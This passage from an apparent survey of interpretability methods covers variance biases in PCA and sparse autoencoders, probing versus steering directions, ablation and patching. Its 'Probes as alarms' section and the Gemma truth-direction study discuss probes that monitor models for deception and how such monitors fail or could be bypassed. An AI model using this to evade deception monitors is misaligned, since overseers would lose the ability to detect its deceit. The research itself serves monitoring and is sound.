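The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods need different intermediate results, which also take up variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance any combination of the hard feature's inputs explained. A large gap remained with this change alone, but it disappeared when they also trained on the hard feature first.

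Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because of how variance is calculated. If a feature moves the activation by the same distance whenever it is present, the variance it causes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the time it is present. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time.

These biases are too inconsistent to correct for. Ordinary convolutional networks trained to classify coloured shapes gave the most variance to colour, the easiest feature. Residual networks gave the most to shape, although they too learned colour first. With the optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, fully trained networks gave slightly more variance to the hard feature than to the easy one.

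Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to share the bias, since their training rewards them for reconstructing high-variance features. They did not test this.

### When similarity scores mislead

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often compare networks with representational similarity analysis. They make a table of how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, do the same for a second network, and correlate the two tables. If the correlation is high, they may conclude that the networks process information in similar ways.

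By this measure, a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks trained on the same hard tasks can look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much a network's activations can change without changing its function. They studied networks with two linear layers, which compute h = W₁x and then y = W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the outputs the same but changes the hidden activations from h to Qh. The table of similarities can change almost arbitrarily as a result. To illustrate this, they chose weights for which the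 hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

They then asked what would make a network prefer one set of activations over another. We can see the answer in a network with a single hidden unit, where h = w₁x and y = w₂h. To output y = x, the network needs w₁w₂ = 1. The weights could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1, and the second pair makes the variance of h 100 times as large.

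If we add noise ξ to the input, the output changes by w₂w₁ξ = ξ, whichever weights we choose. Robustness to input noise therefore says nothing about the size of h. The same goes for accuracy on new inputs, because it also depends only on the product of the weights. But suppose we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight instead. At x = 1, the expected squared error is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

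For small σ, this is about 2σ² when both weights are 1, and about 100σ² when they are 10 and 0.1. Noise in the weights therefore favours balanced weights, which also fixes the size of the hidden activation.

Braun and colleagues prove the same for wider networks. The solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same table of similarities, which the training data determine. Their activations can still differ by a rotation, which does not change dot products.

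Their formulas also tell us when variance is a good guide to effect. Let H be the matrix of hidden activations, with one column for each training example. In the solutions most robust to weight noise,

HHᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂.

The left side describes how large the activations are in each direction, and the right side describes how steeply the output changes along that direction. If the two matrices are equal, ranking directions by activation size gives the same order as ranking them by how steeply the output changes.

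This only holds for one kind of solution. Networks with the smallest total squared weights also have a unique table of similarities, but usually a different one, so two networks can compute the same function and still not match perfectly. The kind of solution that training finds depends on details such as the size of the starting weights. *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* (Grant, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks trained on the same task can look alike or different depending on this size. Very wide networks with large starting weights can look alike even if they learned different tasks.

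Nonlinear networks can also compute the same outputs with very different activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer on any training image. They also tried changes that leave the function unchanged, such as adding units with no outgoing connections, or duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights. These changes made networks more sensitive to weight noise, as in the linear case. The link between variance and effect is less likely to hold in nonlinear networks. The bias towards easy features generally persists under weight decay, which pushes networks towards small weights.

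### Patterns that belong to the data

In January 2025, a group of interpretability researchers argued that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal features of the activations, which may not be the features the network computes with. Suppose a network takes two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes them as if they were unrelated. Its activations will contain the curve, and a good enough decomposition will find it, even though the network's computation doesn't depend on it.

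A decomposition can also capture the right information but divide it into different parts from the ones the network uses. For example, a layer might represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, while later layers use colour and shape separately. Training a sparse autoencoder on that layer favours learning a direction for each of the four combinations, because then only one direction is active at a time instead of two.

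Another example is a network that approximates x² by adding up ten ReLU units with different weights. The activations can vary in many directions, but the output depends only on the direction given by the outgoing weights. PCA on the activations will probably miss this direction, but PCA on the gradients finds it because the gradient of the output with respect to the ten units is always the vector of outgoing weights.

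Critics replied that researchers can test a feature by steering or ablating it, and discard it if this has no effect. They also questioned whether it matters how a decomposition divides up concepts. If we know what "red square" and "red circle" each do to the output, we also know what "red" does. For many purposes, it would be enough to know which concepts a model represents, even if the model combines them differently from the decomposition.

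The proponents answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but are hard to interpret. If we need the later layers to identify which features matter, the activations alone are not enough. The proponents accepted that this does not prove the approach must fail.

Interventions can reject an unused feature once we have found it, but they cannot help if the decomposition misses a feature the network uses. In the easy-and-hard experiment, someone who looked only at the first two principal components would have had no hard feature to test. The argument rests on invented examples, though, so we cannot infer from it how often real decompositions go wrong.

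### Balancing variance and slope

Engineers met the same problem when simplifying models of physical systems, where they wanted to keep only the most important internal states. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* points out that dropping the states that affect the output least can go wrong, because a small input can sometimes push such a state far enough to have a noticeable effect. Balanced truncation instead chooses coordinates in which each state is as easy to excite as it is influential, then drops the states that score low on this shared measure. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2022) extends the idea to nonlinear systems by using the covariances of the states and of the gradients.

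Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed something very similar for neural networks, called the Interaction Basis. It uses two matrices for each layer:

- G is the average of a aᵀ over the data, where a is the activation. It describes how large the activations are in each direction.
- M is the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to a. It describes how steeply the output responds in each direction.

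The method first rotates the activations to their principal components, drops those with practically no variance, and rescales the others to a variance of 1. It then computes M in these new coordinates and rotates again, to the eigenvectors of M. The rescaled activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the second rotation does not change their variances. Finally, the method drops directions that have no effect on the output and multiplies each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

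After this, a coordinate's variance equals its original variance times its squared slope, at least in a simple case like the example with x₁ and x₂:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard deviation | 10 | 0.1 |
| Original slope | 0.01 | 5 |
| Slope after rescaling to a standard deviation of 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation in the Interaction Basis | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The Interaction Basis also removes the freedom that Braun and colleagues used to draw elephants. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer, we get the same basis, apart from possible changes of sign, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal.

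The method does not solve the copied-unit problem, however, because it measures slopes only in directions in which the data vary. If h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the data vary only along the diagonal, so the first step drops every other direction. The one remaining coordinate combines h₁ and h₂, so it cannot show that the network uses only h₁.

### From toy models to GPT-2

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that takes less computation. It works backwards from the last layer, and each layer's Jacobian describes the effect on the next layer instead of the final output. The researchers compared it with PCA by counting how many connections between directions in neighbouring layers they could remove without making the network worse. A basis that matches the way the network computes should need few connections.

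They first compared the two methods on five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. In the final layer, PCA found many directions that seemed to have no effect on the output, but the new method did not. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 such directions for PCA and 3 for the new method across all five networks. The new method needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three. Its directions were no easier to interpret than PCA's.

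The method did better on simple image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 units, where it needed fewer connections than PCA in every network and layer. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve nearly all of the accuracy. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, which PCA had spread over several. To test whether the network used this direction, the researchers set its coordinate to the average value for the correct category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is expected because the edit supplies part of the answer, but accuracy could rise only if later layers used the direction.

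The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 Small, both methods could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, which the researchers consider a fairly large increase. The new method was slightly better in some layers, including most MLP layers, and did somewhat better on a much smaller model. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others were hard to interpret, and PCA's directions were no harder to interpret.

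Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method fails because it can find no more directions than the layer has dimensions. A language model may represent many more features than that by letting them overlap. Combining variance with slope would then identify which parts of the space matter, but not how to divide them into features. Few connections and clear meanings are also demanding goals, and the method could miss them and still rank directions by their effect better than PCA does, even in GPT-2.

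### Larger dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can learn more directions than a layer has dimensions. Researchers can also run the rest of the network on the autoencoder's reconstruction and train the autoencoder to keep the network's output the same. Such an end-to-end autoencoder isn't penalized for ignoring a direction that has no effect on the output, however much it varies. In the example with x₁ and x₂, it would prioritize x₂.

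An autoencoder with separate directions for colour and shape and one with a direction for each of the four combinations can both reproduce the output perfectly, and the penalty for using many directions at once still favours the combinations. A reconstruction could also give the right output by an unnatural route, like the patches that Grant, Han and colleagues warned about. A more direct approach is to train for sparse attributions, so that only a few directions have a large estimated effect on the output. One researcher who tried this in a related project found the training brittle.

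Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) combines slopes with activation statistics after the features have been learned. The method replaces a language model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. The connections between the transcoder's features have fixed weights, which work like slopes because they measure how much one feature would directly add to another if it were active. With so many features, a large weight can connect two features that are never active in the same text. The method reduces the importance of these accidental connections by weighting each connection by how much its two features are active together.

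Suppose a feature receives one connection with a weight of 5 and another with a weight of 1. If the first comes from a feature that is never active at the same time, it contributes nothing on the data, and only the second matters. Co-activation alone can also mislead, because two features can often occur together without being connected. Multiplying weight by co-activation avoids both errors. But the result depends on the data, so a connection that matters only for some unusual new input may get a score of zero.

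Some features may be interpretable from their weights alone, without running the model on any data. *Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, which does this for the features of a transcoder. It matches or outperforms existing methods, but only on features whose meaning does not depend on the context.

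## Does a concept that a probe can read also drive behaviour?

Principal components favour directions in which the activations vary a lot. Probes avoid this bias because researchers train each one to read a chosen property, even if that property explains little of the variance. A linear probe's weights also form a direction, so researchers can try steering the model along it. Whether this works depends on what other properties the activation represents and the directions that represent them.

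### One concept, three vectors

Suppose a language model is continuing a product review. Let c be 1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative, and let n be how emphatic it is, which is a standard Gaussian independent of c. A layer with two coordinates represents both:

a = c·u + n·r, where u = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8).

The two directions are 53 degrees apart. Sentiment and emphasis both raise the score of the word "wonderful", which is M = c + n. We could mean three different things by "the sentiment direction":

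- The best probe ignores emphasis, so its weights are at right angles to r and point along (0.8, −0.6).
- The positive reviews have the average activation u and the negative ones −u, so the difference between the class means points along (1, 0).
- In terms of the coordinates, M = a₁ + 0.5a₂. The steering vector that raises M most for its length is therefore the gradient, which points along (0.89, 0.45).

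The table shows how well each direction separates positive reviews from negative ones, and the effect of adding a unit vector in that direction to the activation.

| Direction | Accuracy | Change in c | Change in n | Change in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 100% | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference | 95% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | 84% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

The direction that is best for reading the concept steers worst, because moving along it also makes the review less emphatic. The best vector for steering depends on the goal. The gradient is best for producing the word "wonderful", but the mean difference is better for making the review more positive without changing its emphasis.

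Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give the general relation in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. If the activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ_W, the best linear probe points along Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, the probe direction is a filter and Δμ is the corresponding pattern.

The probe and the mean difference coincide if multiplying Δμ by Σ_W changes only its length, which would happen in the example if u and r were at right angles. The gradient and the probe coincide if the output depends on the activation only through the probe's score, which would happen if M equalled c. All three coincide if both conditions hold.

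### An inner product for reading and steering

In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed measuring angles differently, so that reading and steering vectors match. In the example, sentiment and emphasis vary independently, but u and r are not at right angles under the ordinary dot product. We can instead define the inner product of two vectors x and y as xᵀAy, with

A = (uuᵀ + rrᵀ)⁻¹.

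Under this inner product, u and r are at right angles and have length 1. Multiplying u by A gives (1, −0.75), which points along the probe's weights. We can now use u both to read c and to change it, because the inner product of u with an activation equals c, and adding u to an activation raises c by 1 without changing n. Here A is also the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix.

Park and colleagues worked with the last layer of a language model, where a concept such as gender corresponds to a change of output word, for example from "king" to "queen". The reading vector is the direction shared by such differences between rows of the unembedding W_U. Their "causal inner product" puts two concepts at right angles if one can change without the other, as gender and language can. It leads to the formula

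steering vector = C⁻¹ × reading vector,

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U.

The formula assumes that a concept has the same direction in every context, and that enough independently changeable concepts exist to span the whole space. It also assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on another. This last assumption is doubtful, since such a draw gives rare fragments the same weight as common words. We can also learn little from the theory about middle layers, where many further computations separate the activation from the word scores. Even where the theory holds, it matches the probe only with the vector that changes one concept in isolation. The gradient of M in the example is a different vector, because M also depends on emphasis.

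### Erasing what a probe reads

Researchers can also remove the property that a probe reads, instead of steering along the probe's direction. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with "amnesic probing". They trained a linear probe to read a property such as part of speech from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They removed the activations' component along the probe's weights, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes could do no better than guessing. Then they measured how much worse BERT filled in missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Removing the properties that probes read best did not reliably do the most damage.

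In the review example, removing one direction is not enough to erase sentiment. Without the coordinate along (0.8, −0.6), the activation still has the coordinate r·a = 0.6c + n, from which a second probe can read sentiment with 73% accuracy. Removing r as well leaves nothing of the activation, so this erases emphasis too. A large effect after erasure may therefore come from losing a different property, and removing random directions is an imperfect control for this.

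A cleaner method is to measure c with the probe and subtract c·u, which points along the mean difference. This leaves n·r, so the emphasis is intact. LEACE, an erasure method that Nora Belrose and others published in 2023, generalises this calculation.

### Three analyses of one inference task

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied all three kinds of analysis to the same network. They trained a BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in tricky ways, and the model judged 88% of new pairs correctly. They suspected that the model first works out how the objects of the two sentences are related, for instance that every "odd idea" is an "idea", and then uses this relation to reach its answer.

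To test this, they patched activations from one pair of sentences into another. They counted a patch as successful only if the model gave the answer their proposed algorithm would give after the same swap. For each location, they tried every ordered pairing of 1,000 examples.

Probes could read the relation between the objects at nearly every location, even after correction for what a probe can learn from arbitrary labels. Patching succeeded at only a few locations, the best of which was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. Integrated gradients gave large attributions to the locations where patching succeeded and small ones to those where it failed.

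This is good evidence that a probe can find information in places where the network doesn't use it in the proposed way. It doesn't show that those places have no effect, because a patch could change the answer and still fail the test. The agreement with integrated gradients is also loose, since an attribution measures how much a location contributes, not what information it carries.

A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a BERT model with random weights, and the probes still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Random layers scramble the words of a review but preserve some of the information in them. The researchers recommend comparing each probe with one trained on a randomised copy of the network. This comparison removed some false discoveries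 and made other effects much smaller.

### Othello

In the best-known case of agreement, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Nonlinear probes could read the state of every square from the model's activations, while linear probes did much worse. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe read a different board, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on that board.

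In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the linear probes had failed because of the way the researchers had labelled the squares. The labels recorded whether a disc was black or white, but the model represents whether it belongs to the player about to move. Write 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

ownership = colour × t.

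Because the players alternate turns, a disc's colour is almost uncorrelated over a game with whether it belongs to the player to move, and a linear probe cannot flip its sign according to whose turn it is. Linear probes became almost perfectly accurate with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty". Adding the probes' directions to the activations also changed the model's moves as intended.

The methods probably agree more easily on this game than on ordinary text. The legal moves depend on the board and on whose turn it is, so the activations are unlikely to contain a version of the board that the model does not use.

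### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them responses that mentioned it. The paper measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

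To test steering, they added each direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the responses from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
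| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, but the best of them steers more than five times as well as the worst. Picking autoencoder features by their detection scores made detection much better and steering slightly worse. The direction trained for both tasks did well at both, which suggests that the tasks are compatible if the training includes both. Asking the model to include the concept in its answers steered it better than any of these directions.

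Part of the difference may arise because the detection test uses finished texts, most of them written by a different model, whereas steering has to make Gemma itself write about the concept. In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov gave each sparse autoencoder feature an input score for how well it matches the text that activates it, and an output score for how much amplifying it promotes the words associated with it. Few features scored highly on both. After they discarded features with low output scores, steering with the rest worked two to three times as well, about as well as methods trained on labelled examples. The autoencoders' poor steering scores in the table may therefore result in large part from how people choose the features.

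### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker also tested the directions that lie between a probe and the mean difference. They used the vectors

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

which have the same form as the template lens. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for other sources of variation, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. The unit for λ is τ, the average variance per dimension within a class.

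Steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes its behaviour. The researchers therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same fixed amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

Detection was best when λ was between about τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was best when λ was between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. In a wider test of ten layers per model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

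The gap was much smaller for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But this gain disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. The finding that directions nearer the mean difference steer better is therefore more reliable than any particular choice of λ.

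Probes and steering vectors also transfer differently from one model to another. The researchers fitted a linear map B from one model's activations to another's. A steering vector v is a change in activation, so it becomes Bv in the second model. A probe scores activations, so they transferred it with the transpose of a map fitted in the opposite direction. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Transferred mean-difference steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the second model's own. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral ones, which may explain part of the loss.

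### Can accuracy predict where steering will work?

A probe might still help researchers decide which layer or concept to steer, even if they should steer along a different direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) offers some support for this in its tests of a direction associated with a model giving up its answer. Ablating this direction had no effect in the two models where its probe scores were 0.632 and 0.710. In a third model, where the score was 0.778, ablation reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest probe was clearly better than chance, so statistical significance did not indicate whether ablation would have an effect. Three models are too few to establish how high a score would need to be to indicate this.

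Probe accuracy can't show which layers drive behaviour when it is near its maximum at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes this in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe that read the whole activation was equally accurate at every layer, although interventions worked in only a few places. A probe limited to one coordinate was more useful, but it narrowed the search only to layers 0 to 15, a range that includes layer 5, where intervention worked.

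*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Logit lens accuracy was a much better predictor of steering's effect. Across 24 concepts, its highest value in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Continents, for example, were easy to read with the logit lens and easy to steer, while most concepts related to odd and even numbers were neither.

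Billa attributes this to the direct path to the output. If the residual stream carries a steering vector v to the end unchanged, v changes the word scores by roughly W_U v, and the logit lens uses the same matrix W_U to read concepts. The correlation is partly a floor effect, because concepts that the logit lens cannot read at all generally can't be steered either. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in others. For geography, steering at the layer selected with the logit lens had only 0.1% of its best possible effect.

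Early layers can be steered. Zahedi and colleagues did so by adding logit-lens vectors at high strength. Billa added mean differences instead, so the choice of vector and its strength both matter.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also found that the logit lens generally gave better interventions than probes or sparse autoencoders. They tried to make four models mention simple topics such as coffee, chess or snow. To intervene with the logit lens, they raised the chosen word's score and used a pseudoinverse of W_U to turn the new scores back into an activation. For a word whose row in W_U is γ, a full pseudoinverse moves the activation along (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹γ. If the rows of W_U average to zero, this is the steering vector that the causal inner product would give for that word. The result is therefore encouraging for that theory, although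 they used an approximate pseudoinverse and did not compare it with adding γ directly. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a simple prompt did better than the interventions.

### Probing and patching the same model

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) found broad agreement between probes and patches in Llama 3 and Mistral. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the answer. Patching early and middle layers at the connective changed Llama's answer. At the end of the prompt, patching the residual stream began to change the answer at around layer 15. Probes at the connective worked best on attention heads in layers 8 to 16. At the end of the prompt, probes on several heads in layers 13 and 14 were close to perfect.

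The agreement is only about which layers matter, and it has exceptions. Probes on some heads in layer 3 were also nearly perfect, perhaps because they mostly identify the connective. The test set had just 30 examples, and there were more than a thousand heads, so some heads could have scored well by luck.

Patching can also show whether a component raises or lowers a model's score, which a probe for the same information would miss. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) patched the attention heads of TAS-B, a model that ranks documents for a search query, to find those that respond when a document contains a search word more often. Three heads accounted for most of the effect on the document's score. Patching them raised the score if the extra word was added at the end of the document and lowered it if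 the word was added at the beginning. A probe could at most have shown that the heads contain information about word counts. They did not train one, so their study doesn't test whether the two methods agree.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model judged factual statements under instructions to answer deceptively. The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed the model's answer to 18.1% of statements, so it drives behaviour to some extent. However, the direction comes from a regression that predicts the activations from the labels, which makes it a pattern, like the mean difference, rather than the weight vector of a trained classifier.

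The researchers then expressed the direction in terms of sparse autoencoder features and ablated 16 features at a time.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the truth score, including how active the feature is | 17.6% |
| High on both alignment with the truth direction and gradient size | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the truth direction only | 6.1% |
| Gradient size only | 5.4% |
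| At random | 0.8% |

Alignment and gradient size both ignore how active a feature is, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. When features were also selected for activity, 16 of them had almost as much effect as the whole direction. As with Ye's experiments, the poor result for gradient size is not evidence against attribution patching, which Tiwari and colleagues did not test.

### Probes as alarms

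Many uses of probes require no steering. A barometer helps people predict storms, even though moving its needle has no effect on the weather. Likewise, a probe that flags deception or harmful requests is useful if it is accurate. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between the claim that researchers can read refusal from a layer and the claim that the layer computes it. A probe supports only the first claim, but that may be enough for monitoring.

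The correlation does have to hold in deployment. Suppose the training data for the review probe contain only emphatic praise and restrained criticism, so that n always equals c. Many probes then fit perfectly, and a small penalty on large weights selects (0.5, 0.25), which gives the score

0.5c + 0.5n.

The probe makes no errors on its training data or on similar test data. But it gives a score of 0 to both a restrained positive review (c = 1, n = −1) and an emphatic complaint.

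*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in models that answer allies and rivals differently. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies failed on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds read the truth perfectly, so the information was present in both. Small pushes along this second probe's direction did not make one of the models more truthful to rivals. At each of four strengths, the largest being 8.6% of the activation's typical length, the model gave no true answers in 1,000 trials, so there was no sign at these strengths that the direction drove its answers.

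The linear probes also did worse when the concept was rare. On the 500 concepts, their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are correct with the share of cases caught, was about 0.91 when half of the texts contained the concept. It fell to about 0.7 when only about 1% did, which is more realistic for a rare danger.

Interventions could help show which correlations will last. If a model's deception depends on a direction, the model cannot stop using that direction and keep deceiving in the same way, whereas a direction that is only a by-product of the deception could disappear without affecting it. Interventions are only a partial safeguard, because the model might have another way to produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that a causal account allows researchers to predict when a method that works on a benchmark will work elsewhere.

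Researchers can also use a probe to choose when to apply a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions, using the mean difference as the steering vector. In one version, they steered only on questions that a probe had flagged. This replaced more of the models' uncertain errors with "I don't know" than steering on every question at a strength that lost equally many correct answers (29 versus 25 percentage points in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen and 17 versus 15 in Gemma). The advantage of reading activations was less clear, because a rule based only on the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer met the researchers' standard in Llama, where the probe fell short, but missed it in Qwen, where the probe succeeded.

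## Do units and attention heads that look relevant matter when removed?

Researchers often study parts of a network, such as single units or attention heads, instead of directions in activation space. They can test whether the network needs a part by removing it, but this test fails if another part can do the same job.

Suppose two units h₁ and h₂ both equal the input x, which is always positive, and the output is y = max(h₁, h₂). Both units correlate perfectly with the output. Setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still equals x, but setting both to zero reduces the output to zero.

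The gradient of y = max(h₁, h₂) is undefined when h₁ = h₂. Raising h₁ slightly raises y by the same amount, but lowering it has no effect, so the slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU to 0 at its kink. With that convention, computing the maximum as h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) gives the gradient (1, 0), while computing it as h₂ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂) gives (0, 1).

The result of patching depends on which input supplies the new value. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in h₁ from x = 3, y rises from 1 to 3. If we run it on x = 3 and patch in h₁ from x = 1, y stays at 3. A researcher who only patches in smaller values would miss both units.

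### Selective units

Early work on image classifiers often singled out units that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity by

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8.

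They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss rose. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

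One likely reason is that selectivity doesn't measure how later layers use a unit. A unit that averages 0.09 on cats and 0.01 on everything else still has a selectivity of 0.8, and its outgoing weights may be tiny. Redundancy could be another reason. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading, and notes that a study removing several units together found signs that selectivity helps.

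Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks don't need to learn selective units, and that learning them sometimes makes a network worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, found that selectivity was important in the first epochs of training, which ablating units in a finished network can't reveal.

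### Grouping units by what drives them and what they drive

Selectivity describes how a unit responds to inputs, while ablation measures its effect on outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared these two perspectives by sorting the units of a layer into groups. They used four measures of how similar two units hᵢ and hⱼ are:

- covariance: |Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|
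- input sensitivity: |mean(∇ₓhᵢ · ∇ₓhⱼ)|, where ∇ₓhᵢ is the gradient of the unit with respect to the input
- output sensitivity: |mean(∂y/∂hᵢ · ∂y/∂hⱼ)|, where y is the vector of the network's outputs
- loss curvature: |mean(∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ)|, where L is the loss.

They call the first two "upstream" measures and the last two "downstream". Each also had a normalised version, which made eight in all. For each measure, an algorithm looked for the grouping with the highest value of

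Q = Σ (share of all similarity that lies within the group − (share that involves the group's units)²),

where the sum runs over the groups. The squared term is the similarity we would expect within a group by chance.

A four-unit layer shows how the groupings can differ. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with the same variance, and let h₁ = h₂ = x₁ and h₃ = h₄ = x₂. The outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₃ and y₂ = h₂ − h₄. Both upstream measures group h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, while output sensitivity groups h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₄. The two groupings have the same modularity (Q = 0.5), but no two units are grouped together in both.

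Lange and colleagues compared the groupings in 249 networks trained on handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the strength and type of regularisation varied. The upstream measures usually agreed with each other about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other.

Input sensitivity consists of gradients but groups units much as covariance does, so the divide is not between correlations and gradients. We can see why when the hidden units are linear in the input. If J is their Jacobian and S is the covariance matrix of the input, the covariance of the units is J S Jᵀ and their input sensitivity is J Jᵀ. Neither formula involves the layers that follow.

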